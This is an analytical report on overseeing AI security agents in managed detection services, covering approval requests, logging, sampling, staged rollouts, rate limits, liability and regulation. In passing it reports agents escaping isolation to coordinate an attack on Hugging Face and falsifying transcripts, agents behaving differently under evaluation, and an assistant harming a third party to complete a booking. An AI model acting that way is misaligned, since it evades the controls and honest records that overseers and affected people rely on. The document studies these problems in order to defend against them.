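In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what an approval request should show when an action looks harmless on its own. For example, a security agent might ask to send an incident report to the accountant's firm, an approved recipient, after copying another client's case notes into the report three steps earlier. Eighty volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe requests in one of four formats.

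| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked to the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

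Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Linking them may also have helped, but the adjusted difference between the last two formats was a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People with the best format still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, linking the facts didn't help, and both groups approved 7 of 30.

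The facts in these requests came from a separate record of what the agent had done, not from the agent's own account. That seems wise, because false verdicts with plausible explanations misled many analysts in Bono's trial. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), a study of 12 analysts and 12 students, similarly found that novices tended to over-trust explanations in prose. Participants judged 65% of alerts correctly with only a confidence score and 82% when they could also open the reasoning behind it. The study was small, and Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks.

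A request to disable the accountant's account should therefore show the unfamiliar device, her earlier foreign logins and the new forwarding rule, each with a link to the original log entry. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the action can be undone. The analyst approving the request should see what harm the client has said a lockout would do that day, because the analyst has no other way of knowing.

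Another remedy is to have analysts record their own verdict before they see the agent's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above 25%. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Analysts who judge first can still be misled, but the provider gets a record of when the agent changed their minds and whether it should have. Because this method requires a full investigation by hand, it suits a random sample of cases and the most disruptive actions.

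Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, from the hacker conference DEF CON 34, proposes a quicker version in which the approver types a prediction of the agent's next action before approving it. It includes a way to test the idea with planted misbehaviour, but no results.

Planted errors are also useful in daily work. The provider could add false requests to the queue, such as a convincing case for disabling an account after a harmless login, and have software discard any approval so that nobody loses access. If 1% of the 1,270 daily reviews were planted, analysts would spend about two extra hours a day on them. After a month the provider would have about 380 results. If analysts caught 80% of the planted errors, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Each analyst would have seen only about ten, too few to rank individuals fairly. The provider should also count how often analysts refuse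 genuine requests, because someone who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

### When waiting helps the attacker

All these remedies take time, which an intruder can use. Mohsin and colleagues warn that requiring human control everywhere creates bottlenecks. The fastest attackers that Palo Alto Networks investigated took 72 minutes to steal data.

Staffing strongly affects how much of that time an approval uses up. The 1,270 daily reviews would keep 8.8 analysts busy around the clock. The table below uses a standard queueing formula and assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate and that reviews vary randomly around ten minutes. It also assumes that an intruder does 100 units of damage an hour and a wrong disruption does 50 units.

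| Analysts on duty | Average wait before review starts | Wait plus review | Act without waiting above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 52 minutes | 62 minutes | 33% |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 66% |
| 12 | 45 seconds | 11 minutes | 74% |

Adding a tenth analyst cuts the average wait by 47 minutes and doubles how sure an agent must be to act without asking. An agent that is 50% sure should act if nine analysts are on duty but ask first if there are ten. Real alerts come in bursts, so actual waits would be longer. The provider can shorten the wait for urgent cases by putting containment requests at the front of the queue.

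A careless approver also makes waiting less worthwhile. Suppose the analyst wrongly approves a share *a* of the requests about harmless activity. Waiting then prevents only a share 1 − *a* of the needless disruptions, and the threshold falls to

(1 − *a*)*D* / [*L* + (1 − *a*)*D*]

In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the verdicts agreed with 54% of the incorrect "malicious" ones. With *L* = 100 and *D* = 50, that rate would lower the threshold from 33% to 19%. If analysts approved everything, the threshold would be zero, because the approval step would delay every containment and prevent no mistakes. Waiting is worth even less if analysts also refuse to contain some real attacks.

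When an action is quick to undo, the provider can avoid most of this conflict by letting the agent act first and then ask for permission to continue. The agent might suspend the accountant's account for 30 minutes while an analyst reviews the case. The client should decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers in time. An ordinary account could stay suspended until someone answers. A server that takes customers' payments might come back online after 30 minutes unless an analyst has confirmed the attack.

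## Watching the agents and limiting how far a fault spreads

An analyst who approves a lockout at the accountant's firm sees only that case, not that the same agents have locked 400 accounts at other clients in the past hour, or that they closed an alert about a real attack without asking anybody. To catch faults like these, the provider has to watch the agents as a group. It also has to limit how much they can do before somebody notices a fault.

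### What to record about each decision

Suppose the agents closed the São Paulo alert as harmless, and two weeks later one of the firm's clients paid a forged invoice. Running the case again may not show why the agents closed the alert, because they could reach a different verdict. By then the SIEM may have deleted the old logins, and the provider may have changed the model. The firm therefore has to save what the agents saw and did when they handled the alert.

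| What to record | In the accountant's case | What it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| Client and case | The firm, the alert and the credential the agents used | Whether the agents stayed within one client's data |
| Versions | The model, each agent's instructions, the tools and the detection rules | Which other verdicts the same fault may have affected |
| Evidence | Every search, its exact terms, and whether it found records, found none or failed | Whether the agents never saw the forwarding rule or saw it and ignored it |
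| Messages | What each agent passed to the next, and what the next took it to mean | Where the mistake entered |
| Verdict and action | The verdict with its reasons, and any command with its result | What happened to the client |
| Approval | Who approved the action, what the request showed and how long the person took | Whether the approver could have caught the mistake |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends logging what an agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. In the report's example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without naming the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The message was accurate, so a log of messages alone wouldn't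 show where the error came from.

A form with a field for the departure airport would have prevented the mistake, because the booking agent would have found the field empty and asked. Security agents could use a similar form with a field for the period searched, so that "no earlier foreign logins" from a one-day search couldn't be mistaken for the result of a 30-day search.

Storing all this takes little space. The four-agent triage design processed about 37,000 tokens per alert, roughly 150 kilobytes of text, so 100,000 alerts a day would fill about 15 gigabytes. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, warns that long, repetitive logs make useful signals hard to find. Separate fields help because software can then list every case that used a particular version or note.

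Records can also go missing when the system is busiest. In early runs of the MemClaw test, the service rejected notes that arrived faster than ten a second, which broke some of the chains of notes. Margalit and colleagues could trace every chain only after they wrote notes more slowly. A provider's log with a similar limit would lose entries during a burst of alerts, so the logging software should queue entries instead of dropping them.

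Critical Start promises a complete audit trail for every action its agents take, according to Help Net Security's *Critical Start expands MDR capabilities with multi-agent AI system*. A client should ask whether the trail records the version of each agent's instructions, since one of the agents keeps proposing changes to them.

### Normal logs from a group that is going wrong

A complete record may still show no agent at fault. Reid and colleagues describe harm that comes from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Suppose a phishing campaign reaches everyone in a client's payroll department. Twelve agents each investigate one employee's login, find it suspicious and suspend the account. Each log shows good evidence and a permitted action, but together the agents have stopped the client from paying its staff. Only a count of suspensions by department would reveal the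 problem.

Shared files can spread a mistake even when agents exchange no messages about it. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that didn't exist. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies didn't prevent this mistake. A provider should therefore record which agent created each shared note and on what evidence.

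In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. METR, an AI research organisation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they were among roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. The 1,200 agents instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so no single agent's transcript could show the whole operation. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

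A provider needs records that its agents can't alter. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and checking their reports against several independent monitoring systems. For example, if an agent reports that it suspended an account, the provider can check the client's identity system, which keeps its own list of suspensions.

### Why random checks find few missed attacks

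Many providers could check closed alerts by having analysts reopen a random sample. At the rates measured for the four-agent triage design, a million alerts with 1,000 from attacks would lead to about 987,000 closures, 31 of them missed attacks. A random 1% of the closures would contain 0.31 missed attacks on average, and the chance that it contained any would be

1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27%

Checking those 9,870 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,650 hours. For a 95% chance of including at least one missed attack, analysts would have to check about 9% of the closures, which would take around 15,000 hours.

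The analyst also has to recognise the attack. In Bono's trial, analysts who had seen a false "not malicious" verdict caught only 54% of the phishing emails. At that rate, the chance that an analyst finds a missed attack in the 1% sample falls to about 15%.

A sample without any missed attacks is therefore weak evidence that the agents work well. Even if the agents had wrongly closed 298 of the 1,000 attack alerts, a 1% sample would include none of those 298 about 5% of the time.

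Random sampling is much better at finding common faults in how agents work. If agents treated a failed search as one that found nothing in 1% of closures, the same sample would contain about 99 examples.

### Where to look instead

Three other methods find different kinds of missed attack.

| Method | What it detects | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Planted attacks | Failures on known kinds of attack, including missing logs | Kinds of attack the testers didn't think of |
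| Targeted sampling | Mistakes that leave a warning sign, such as a failed search | Mistakes that look like good investigations |
| Comparison across clients | Sudden changes, and different verdicts on similar evidence | Mistakes the agents have always made everywhere |

Planted attacks are as useful in the live service as before release, because the provider knows how the agents should respond to each one. If it planted 300 a month and the agents missed 3.1%, it would see about nine misses a month, enough to notice if the rate tripled. The planted attacks have to look like real ones. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so using an account with "test" in its name could make them seem to perform better than they do.

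Targeted sampling depends on how good the warning signs are. Across the five single-model approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested, 18% of closures where the searches had found no records were missed attacks, compared with 9% of other closures. If the four-agent design's mistakes followed the same pattern, checking 9,870 closures where the searches had found no records would raise the chance of finding a missed attack only from 27% to about 40%.

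Combining several signs could work much better. Suppose failed searches, unusual permissions and low confidence together marked 5% of closures, and these contained 20 of the 31 missed attacks. Checking 9,870 of these closures would reveal four missed attacks on average, with a 99% chance of finding at least one. The provider would have to test whether its signs were that good, for example by planting attacks and counting how many of the missed ones the signs marked.

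Disagreement with a second model may also be a sign of a mistake, but models tend to make the same ones. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Comparing clients can reveal that agents escalated a login at one firm and closed a similar login from the same address at another. It can also reveal a drop in escalations that no single client would notice. At the rates above, a client with 100 alerts a day would have no escalations on 28% of days. A thousand such clients would have about 1,270 escalations a day, usually between 1,200 and 1,340 if alerts were independent. A fall to 1,000 after a change in the agents' instructions would stand out the same day, though real attacks come in bursts and would widen the normal range. The provider needs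 the comparison within hours to stop a fault, so a monthly review like Critical Start's would come too late.

### How one file crashed millions of computers

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). The update was a file of detection rules, much like the rules that providers' agents now write for many clients at once. No AI agent was reported to be involved in the failure.

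CrowdStrike's customers run a program called a sensor on each computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that in February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and the first rules all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The tool that checked rules before release passed this one because it was also designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

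CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists four earlier rules of the same type that had worked as expected, which gave the company reason for confidence. It also shows that CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but not rule files. The company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected computers that hadn't yet received the file, but the number of sensors online took until 29 July to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

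CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the sensor check the length of its list before reading. The company now tests every field with a specific value, and tests each new rule as well as each new type. It sends new rules to a small group of computers first and then to successively larger groups, waiting at each stage to gather data, and withdraws any rule that causes problems. Customers can choose when and where they receive rules. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review its code.

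The report appeared 18 days after the crash, too early to show how well these changes worked. The corrected count prevents a repeat of this failure, while staged release can also limit faults that nobody has thought of.

### Releasing a change in stages

A provider with 10,000 clients changes its agents' instructions, and the agents start suspending harmless accounts. Staff notice after two hours. If the provider gave the change to only 1% of clients first, the fault affects 100 clients instead of all 10,000.

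The benefit of expanding in stages depends on waiting longer between stages than the fault takes to appear. The next table is based on a provider that starts with 100 clients, expands to 1,000 after four hours and to 5,000 a day later, and reaches everyone after another day.

| Staff notice the fault after | Clients affected, staged release | Clients affected, immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 100 | 10,000 |
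| 12 hours | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 days | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 weeks | 10,000 | 10,000 |

People notice a crash or a locked account quickly, but they may not notice a missed attack for weeks. In two hours, 100 clients with 100 alerts a day each would produce about 830 alerts. If the new version wrongly suspended an account in 1% of them, about eight people would complain. But if one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, those 830 would include fewer than one real attack on average, so a version that missed every attack could go unnoticed. The provider should therefore plant a test attack at each of the 100 clients before it expands the release.

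The choice of clients matters as well. Suppose one client in 200 uses an email system that the new version misreads. A random sample of 100 clients has a 61% chance of including none of these clients, so the provider should deliberately include each important type. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) suggests letting customers choose between "Early Access" and "Stable" groups. This allows for their different attitudes to risk, but volunteers may not be typical of other customers.

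The clients still on the old version provide a comparison. If escalations fall by a fifth in the first group to be updated but stay level among the other clients, the new version is a more likely cause than a drop in attacks that day.

### Limits on actions and automatic stops

A limit on actions works whatever the cause of a fault. This includes faults that staged release can't contain because the provider didn't knowingly release them, such as a supplier's unannounced change to a model or a false note in shared memory.

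Suppose the agents normally suspend about 20 accounts an hour across all clients, and ordinary software stops them at 40. If suspensions were independent, normal activity would exceed that limit about once in four and a half years. A fault that would have suspended 10,000 accounts would suspend only 40. The stop should last until a person has investigated the cause. If it reset every hour, the agents could suspend 600 accounts during a 15-hour night.

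Real attacks come in bursts, so the limit may also block a response that a client urgently needs. Stopping ransomware at one firm might mean isolating 200 computers within minutes. Each client should have its own limit, and the system should call an analyst who can raise that client's limit when it is reached. If all clients shared one limit, an attacker could use it up by setting off easily triggered alerts at one client before attacking another.

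After the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended having a way to interrupt or halt agents. Switching them off would leave alerts unread, so the provider should also be able to stop them from acting while letting them continue to investigate. If the agents' verdicts are wrong, the provider has to send the alerts to people and fixed rules instead. According to Help Net Security, Critical Start claims that its rules and analysts can continue "at full capacity without degradation" if the AI is unavailable. The company also says the AI cuts investigation time, so keeping up without it would presumably require spare analysts.

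### What rollback can and can't undo

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies that use agents to be able to halt them and restore the last known safe state. For a provider, that means restoring the model, instructions, tools and shared notes together, because old instructions may not work properly with a new model. But the supplier may no longer offer the old model.

Going back to the old version stops new mistakes but leaves the earlier ones in place. The provider still has to restore accounts, delete false notes and recheck every alert that the faulty version closed, using the decision records to find them all. If the faulty version ran for two hours at 100 clients, rechecking about 830 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 140 hours. If it ran that long at all 10,000 clients, rechecking would take nearly 14,000 hours.

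Some effects are permanent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to book a class for its user, and couldn't reverse the change. A provider can give the accountant her account back but can't recover the hours she lost before a deadline, or the data an intruder copied after the agents closed the alert.

CISA recommends rehearsing these emergencies. A rehearsal would show before a real emergency, for instance, whether restoring the old instructions also restores the old detection rules.

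### When a new attack can't wait

Staged release leaves most clients without a new defence for a while. Suppose a new attack succeeds each hour against one in 2,000 of the clients that lack a detection rule. On the schedule in the table above, attackers would break into about 190 clients before the rule reached everyone. A provider needs a faster way to release urgent defences, and CISA expects urgent security fixes to move at a different speed from routine updates.

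A short first stage keeps much of the protection. If 100 clients get the rule half an hour before the rest, the delay allows only two or three extra break-ins. Suppose the rule has a 1% chance of containing a fault that disrupts every client that receives it, and half an hour is enough to reveal 80% of such faults. Immediate release would disrupt 100 clients on average, and the short stage reduces this to about 21. The delay is worthwhile unless a break-in is more than about 32 times as bad as a disruption. A break-in may be that much worse than a briefly locked account, but not that much worse than a crashed network.

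The provider can reduce this conflict by limiting what the rule can do at first. It could send the rule to every client after a few minutes of automatic checks, but let it only raise alerts until the first 100 clients have tested it with containment switched on. A bad rule would then waste analysts' time without locking anyone out. A rule that can only raise alerts still needs the automatic checks, because CrowdStrike's faulty update was only meant to gather data about possible new attack methods.

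An urgent rule should also be narrow, for example by looking for a single hostile address, and a second person should approve it. The limits on actions should stay in force, and the rule should expire after two days unless it has passed the tests that the provider skipped. Only a few named people should be able to declare a change urgent, since engineers under pressure will be tempted to use the faster path for ordinary work. CrowdStrike described its July update as part of regular operations, so releasing it in stages would probably have reduced its customers' protection only slightly.

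## Who answers for what the agents do

Staged release and limits on actions reduce how many people a fault affects, but somebody still has to answer for the harm. In a hypothetical case, a pharmacist at a Belgian hospital logs in from home at two in the morning to check an urgent prescription. She is using a new tablet, so the provider's agent mistakes her for an intruder and disables her account. The hospital's on-call technician restores it three hours later, and in the meantime a patient gets a drug late.

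### One lockout, five parties

Suppose several things went wrong. The company that developed the language model had released a version that gave more weight to unfamiliar devices. The provider had tested that version on office workers but not on hospital staff. The hospital wanted a phone call before anyone disabled a pharmacist's account, but it had told only the reseller that sold it the service, and the reseller never passed the request on.

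| Party | What it controls | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's behaviour and how long old versions stay available | Described the change to its customers |
| Provider | The choice of model, the agents' instructions and tools, testing, and limits on actions | Tested the new version on hospital logins |
| Reseller | What it promises and what it passes on | Forwarded the hospital's request |
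| Hospital | Pre-authorised actions, protected accounts and on-call staff | Checked its settings in the provider's own system |
| Pharmacist | Little beyond her own devices | Registered the tablet, if the hospital had a way to do so |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a similar chain of companies. Under the framework, the organisation that deploys the agents is accountable for what they do. In MDR that could be the provider, which runs the agents, or the hospital, which lets them into its systems, so their contract has to divide the responsibilities.

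Responsibility is harder to assign when a client buys through a reseller. Under Critical Start's *Terms of Service* (2020), the client pays the reseller, but Critical Start's terms govern the use of the service, and nothing the client agrees with the reseller binds Critical Start. If the hospital had bought on such terms, the reseller's promise of a phone call would not have bound the provider.

The hospital would normally have no contract with the model developer either, so it depends on the provider to answer for the model. Critical Start's *Terms of Service Agreement* (2024) keeps the company responsible for work it subcontracts. Binary Defense's *BD Platform*, a page of service terms from another provider, excludes from its service levels any failure caused by an outage of a third-party product. A client should ask whether that exclusion covers the language model, because a model outage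 could leave the client's alerts unread.

### What a client could recover

Critical Start's 2024 terms predate its ten-agent service and don't apply to clients that have negotiated their own agreements. They still show how little a client may recover under a standard contract after a wrongful containment.

The terms generally cap each side's liability at the fees for the previous twelve months. They also exclude lost revenue, downtime costs and loss of use, which are the main losses in a lockout. If the hospital paid €120,000 a year, it could recover up to €120,000 for other kinds of loss but nothing for the hours its pharmacy was idle. It would have 18 months to bring a claim.

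Harm to the patient is different, because the terms don't limit liability for death or injury caused by negligence. But if the patient sued the hospital, the injury clause would require the provider to cover the hospital's costs only if the provider had been grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Testing a new model on the wrong kind of client might be careless without being grossly negligent.

Pre-authorisation can also shift responsibility to the client. Critical Start isolates computers it suspects an attacker has compromised unless the client opts out, and the client must list any servers that Critical Start may not isolate without written permission. A hospital that forgot to list its pharmacy server would have a weaker complaint if Critical Start isolated it. The client must also cover certain claims by outsiders about lawful actions that Critical Start took at the client's direction.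 If the pharmacist sued Critical Start, the company and the hospital might argue over whether a general permission given months earlier counts as a direction.

A cap for each client offers less protection when a fault affects all of them. Suppose 10,000 clients each pay €50,000 a year and each has a valid claim for the full amount. The provider would owe €500 million, its entire annual revenue from them. If its insurance paid at most €20 million for the whole event, each client's share would be €2,000. A client should ask whether the insurer's limit applies to each claim or to all claims from one fault combined.

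### What Critical Start's guarantees cover

Critical Start presents its service guarantees as evidence of accountability. According to Help Net Security, the company claims that no competitor of its kind has matched them. The guarantees on Critical Start's website cover response times, notification and platform availability, but not whether the verdicts are right.

The company promises an average response time of 60 minutes on all three tiers of the service. Only on the top tier does it also promise to respond to each critical or high-severity alert within 60 minutes. An average of under 60 minutes can still include a long delay. If analysts answered 20 alerts in five minutes each and another after ten hours, the average would be 33 minutes. The company advertises a mean response time of "under 60 seconds", but the hour it guarantees is 60 times as long.

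The response guarantee covers only alerts that the provider classifies as a threat, a mitigated threat or a test of the client's defences. An attack that the service closes as harmless does not count towards the average response time, but the pharmacist's lockout could count as a fast response to a threat and improve that average.

Under the older 2024 agreement, the time to detection ends when someone assigns the alert to an analyst or when the alert's tag, priority or comment changes, so it can end before anyone has investigated. The wording doesn't require a person to make the change, so an agent might end the count by adding a comment. That agreement promised 99.9% availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The current page promises 98%, which allows more than 14 hours, although the two figures may measure availability differently.

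Breaking a guarantee costs the provider little. Under the 2024 terms, if the provider missed its monthly target for resolving alerts, the client got a credit of 15% of that month's fee, and total credits were capped at 50% of the fee. The hospital paying €120,000 a year would get €1,500 for the missed target and at most €5,000 for the month. Credits are the only remedy for missing these service levels, and the client has to claim them within 30 days. Secureworks has a similar deadline for outage claims and rejects requests without "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line.

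### Duties that a contract can't remove

EU law gives the provider and its clients duties whatever their contract says. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers hospitals and medium-sized and large managed security service providers. Member states had to write it into national law by 17 October 2024, and Belgium's law took effect the next day. A provider from outside the EU that serves clients in the EU must appoint a representative in a member state.

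NIS2 requires both companies to manage their security risks, including those from suppliers. Their senior management must approve the measures and can be liable for failing to comply. After a significant incident, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Losing access to a service can count as an incident even if no attacker was involved. The EU's detailed rules for providers, from October 2024, count an incident as significant if it could cause considerable damage to someone's health. One short lockout might not meet that test, but a fault that locked pharmacists out at 50 hospitals probably would.

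The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, treats the hospital as the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. The provider is usually a processor, which may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions. The provider needs the controller's permission to bring in another company, such as a model developer, to process the data. It must also allow audits and give the controller the information needed to check compliance.

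Using one client's data to improve the service for others is harder to fit into these roles. The 2024 terms give Critical Start a permanent right to use data from security events to improve its service for all its customers, provided that combined data don't reveal the client. If the data still identify individual employees, a provider that uses the data for its own purposes may become a controller, with a controller's duties towards those employees.

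The pharmacist has no rights under the contract, because the Critical Start terms exclude third parties. The GDPR gives her a separate claim for damage against the hospital, or against the provider if it broke its duties as a data processor or ignored the hospital's instructions. But she would have to show that someone broke the regulation, and a mistaken verdict alone may not be enough to show that.

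Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A three-hour lockout probably doesn't qualify, but a suspension that cost the pharmacist a week's pay might. Employee risk scores are a bigger concern because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about credit scores, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. An employer that disciplined staff largely on the basis of a phishing score could break the rule even if a manager signed the disciplinary letter. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to this article and to the deadlines for reporting data breaches, so clients should check the current text.

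Banks, insurers and other financial firms must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. A bank that buys security monitoring remains fully responsible for its own compliance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include precise performance targets, an exit plan and unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect the rights of the provider's other clients, DORA allows the bank and the provider to agree on another form of assurance.

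Critical Start's standard terms wouldn't meet that requirement as written. They normally allow one inspection a year with 30 days' notice, and the auditor may watch the security operations centre only through a viewing window, to protect other clients' data. The auditor also can't take away sensitive documents, whereas DORA gives the bank a right to copies. A bank would have to negotiate different terms, while a small accountancy firm would probably have to accept the standard ones.

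### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, and its list of those uses doesn't name security monitoring. The list does include safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of utilities such as water and electricity. But according to the Act's introductory text, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, so an agent that only judges logins and suspends accounts is probably outside the high-risk rules.

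The Act's list could also cover employee risk scores, since it includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. There is a good case that a score used only to select the next phishing lesson falls outside the list. That case is weaker when managers can look up employees' scores by name, as they can in KnowBe4's product. The Act exempts some systems that do minor or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile individuals. A security agent that scores employees as possible insider threats raises the same difficulty.

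If a system is high-risk, the employer must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

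### The British bill

Britain plans to regulate many of the same providers. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would extend cyber rules to managed service providers, and InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* lists security operations centres among the services covered. TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* says the duties would fall on medium and large providers that serve the UK, and Mayer Brown (2025) adds that this includes providers established elsewhere. An American company that monitored the accountant's firm in Leeds could therefore have duties under the bill, though the firm itself probably wouldn't.

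Shelby's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) describes 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents, like those in NIS2. The bill also has a clause on notifying customers, which would help clients that now depend on their contract for such notice. In its 2024 terms, Critical Start promises to notify a client within 48 hours of becoming aware of a confirmed breach of the client's data.

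These duties don't yet apply. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reported in June that the House of Commons had finished with the bill. ComplianceHub.Wiki said the bill was due to reach committee stage in the House of Lords on 1 September, and expected it to become law in late 2026 but have little practical effect until about 2028. The government still has to set many detailed requirements in further legislation.

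### Official guidance on agents

Government bodies have also published advice on AI agents, but none of it is binding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at the earliest stage, and its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft proposal for a project. The project would adapt existing login standards to agents and make each action traceable to the person who delegated the authority for it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, scheduled a session on the next steps for 10 November 2026.

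The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies is more detailed, as is IMDA's framework. The last column shows what a provider with many clients would still have to work out.

| Subject | National cyber agencies | IMDA | What many clients add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent, listed in a trusted registry | A unique identity tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent | The record must also name the client |
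| Least privilege | The narrowest possible permissions, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions | No more authority than the person who authorised the agent | An analyst who can access every client could pass all of that access to an agent |
| Logging | One log of all exchanges between agents, plus the tools they used | Buyers should ask suppliers for logs of tool calls and data access | Each client needs its own records without anyone else's data |
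| Human approval | A person approves high-impact actions, and the agent doesn't decide which ones need approval | A person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions | Someone must decide whether the provider or the client approves |

IMDA comes closer to addressing the many-client problem. It acknowledges that current login systems don't easily handle one agent acting for several people with different permissions. It also advises buyers on agents that other companies run, suggesting that they give those agents less access or find another solution if the supplier won't provide adequate controls or logs.

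Some of the advice fits security work badly. IMDA suggests blocking an agent's action when nobody is available to approve it. At night, that could leave an intruder in a mailbox until morning. The cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would stop an agent from disabling a pharmacist's account, and perhaps rule out most automatic containment.

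The guidance can still have legal consequences. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents even though following the framework is voluntary. A regulator might use such guidance to judge whether a provider's security measures were adequate, and a client can make parts of it binding by writing them into the contract.

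### What a client needs to check its provider

The hospital needs the complete record of the pharmacist's case, including the versions of the model and instructions the agent used, to find out why it locked her out. Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus* defines a case record as including the analysis, communications and response actions, but the definition doesn't mention model or instruction versions. A client should ask for them and save its own copies regularly. Under Critical Start's 2024 terms, a client has 30 days after the contract ends to request its archived data, but may have 18 months to bring a claim.

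The hospital should also be able to see and change its approval settings in the provider's live system. If it had looked there, it would have found that the reseller hadn't passed on its request. To choose the settings, it could use a method from Dayos, a software company in IMDA's framework. Dayos sorts requests by harm and reversibility, as the approval gate described earlier does, but it also considers whether a person can realistically review each type. Its agent resets passwords on its own but never changes permissions. The hospital could score actions on its pharmacists' accounts separately from those on office accounts.

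Providers should give clients advance notice of changes to the service. Sophos' updated service descriptions take effect when the company posts them online, so a client that doesn't check the page could miss one. In its 2024 terms, Critical Start promises 48 hours' notice of high-impact changes to its platform, but it doesn't make clear whether a new model counts. The contract should name the changes that require notice, such as a new model or a new power to act, and let the client postpone them. As an exception, the provider can deploy urgent detection rules first and notify the client afterwards.

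Error rates are useful only if they come from similar clients and use a sensible denominator. Suppose a provider's agents suspended 400 accounts at hospitals last year, and 60 of the suspensions (15%) were mistakes. If the same hospitals had three million logins, the provider could advertise an error rate of 0.002%. A hospital should ask for the number of suspensions and the number that were mistaken, along with the number of planted attacks at hospitals and how many the agents missed. It may want to plant some itself. Critical Start's 2024 terms exclude periods of client testing from the service levels, so the contract should require the provider to report test results anyway.

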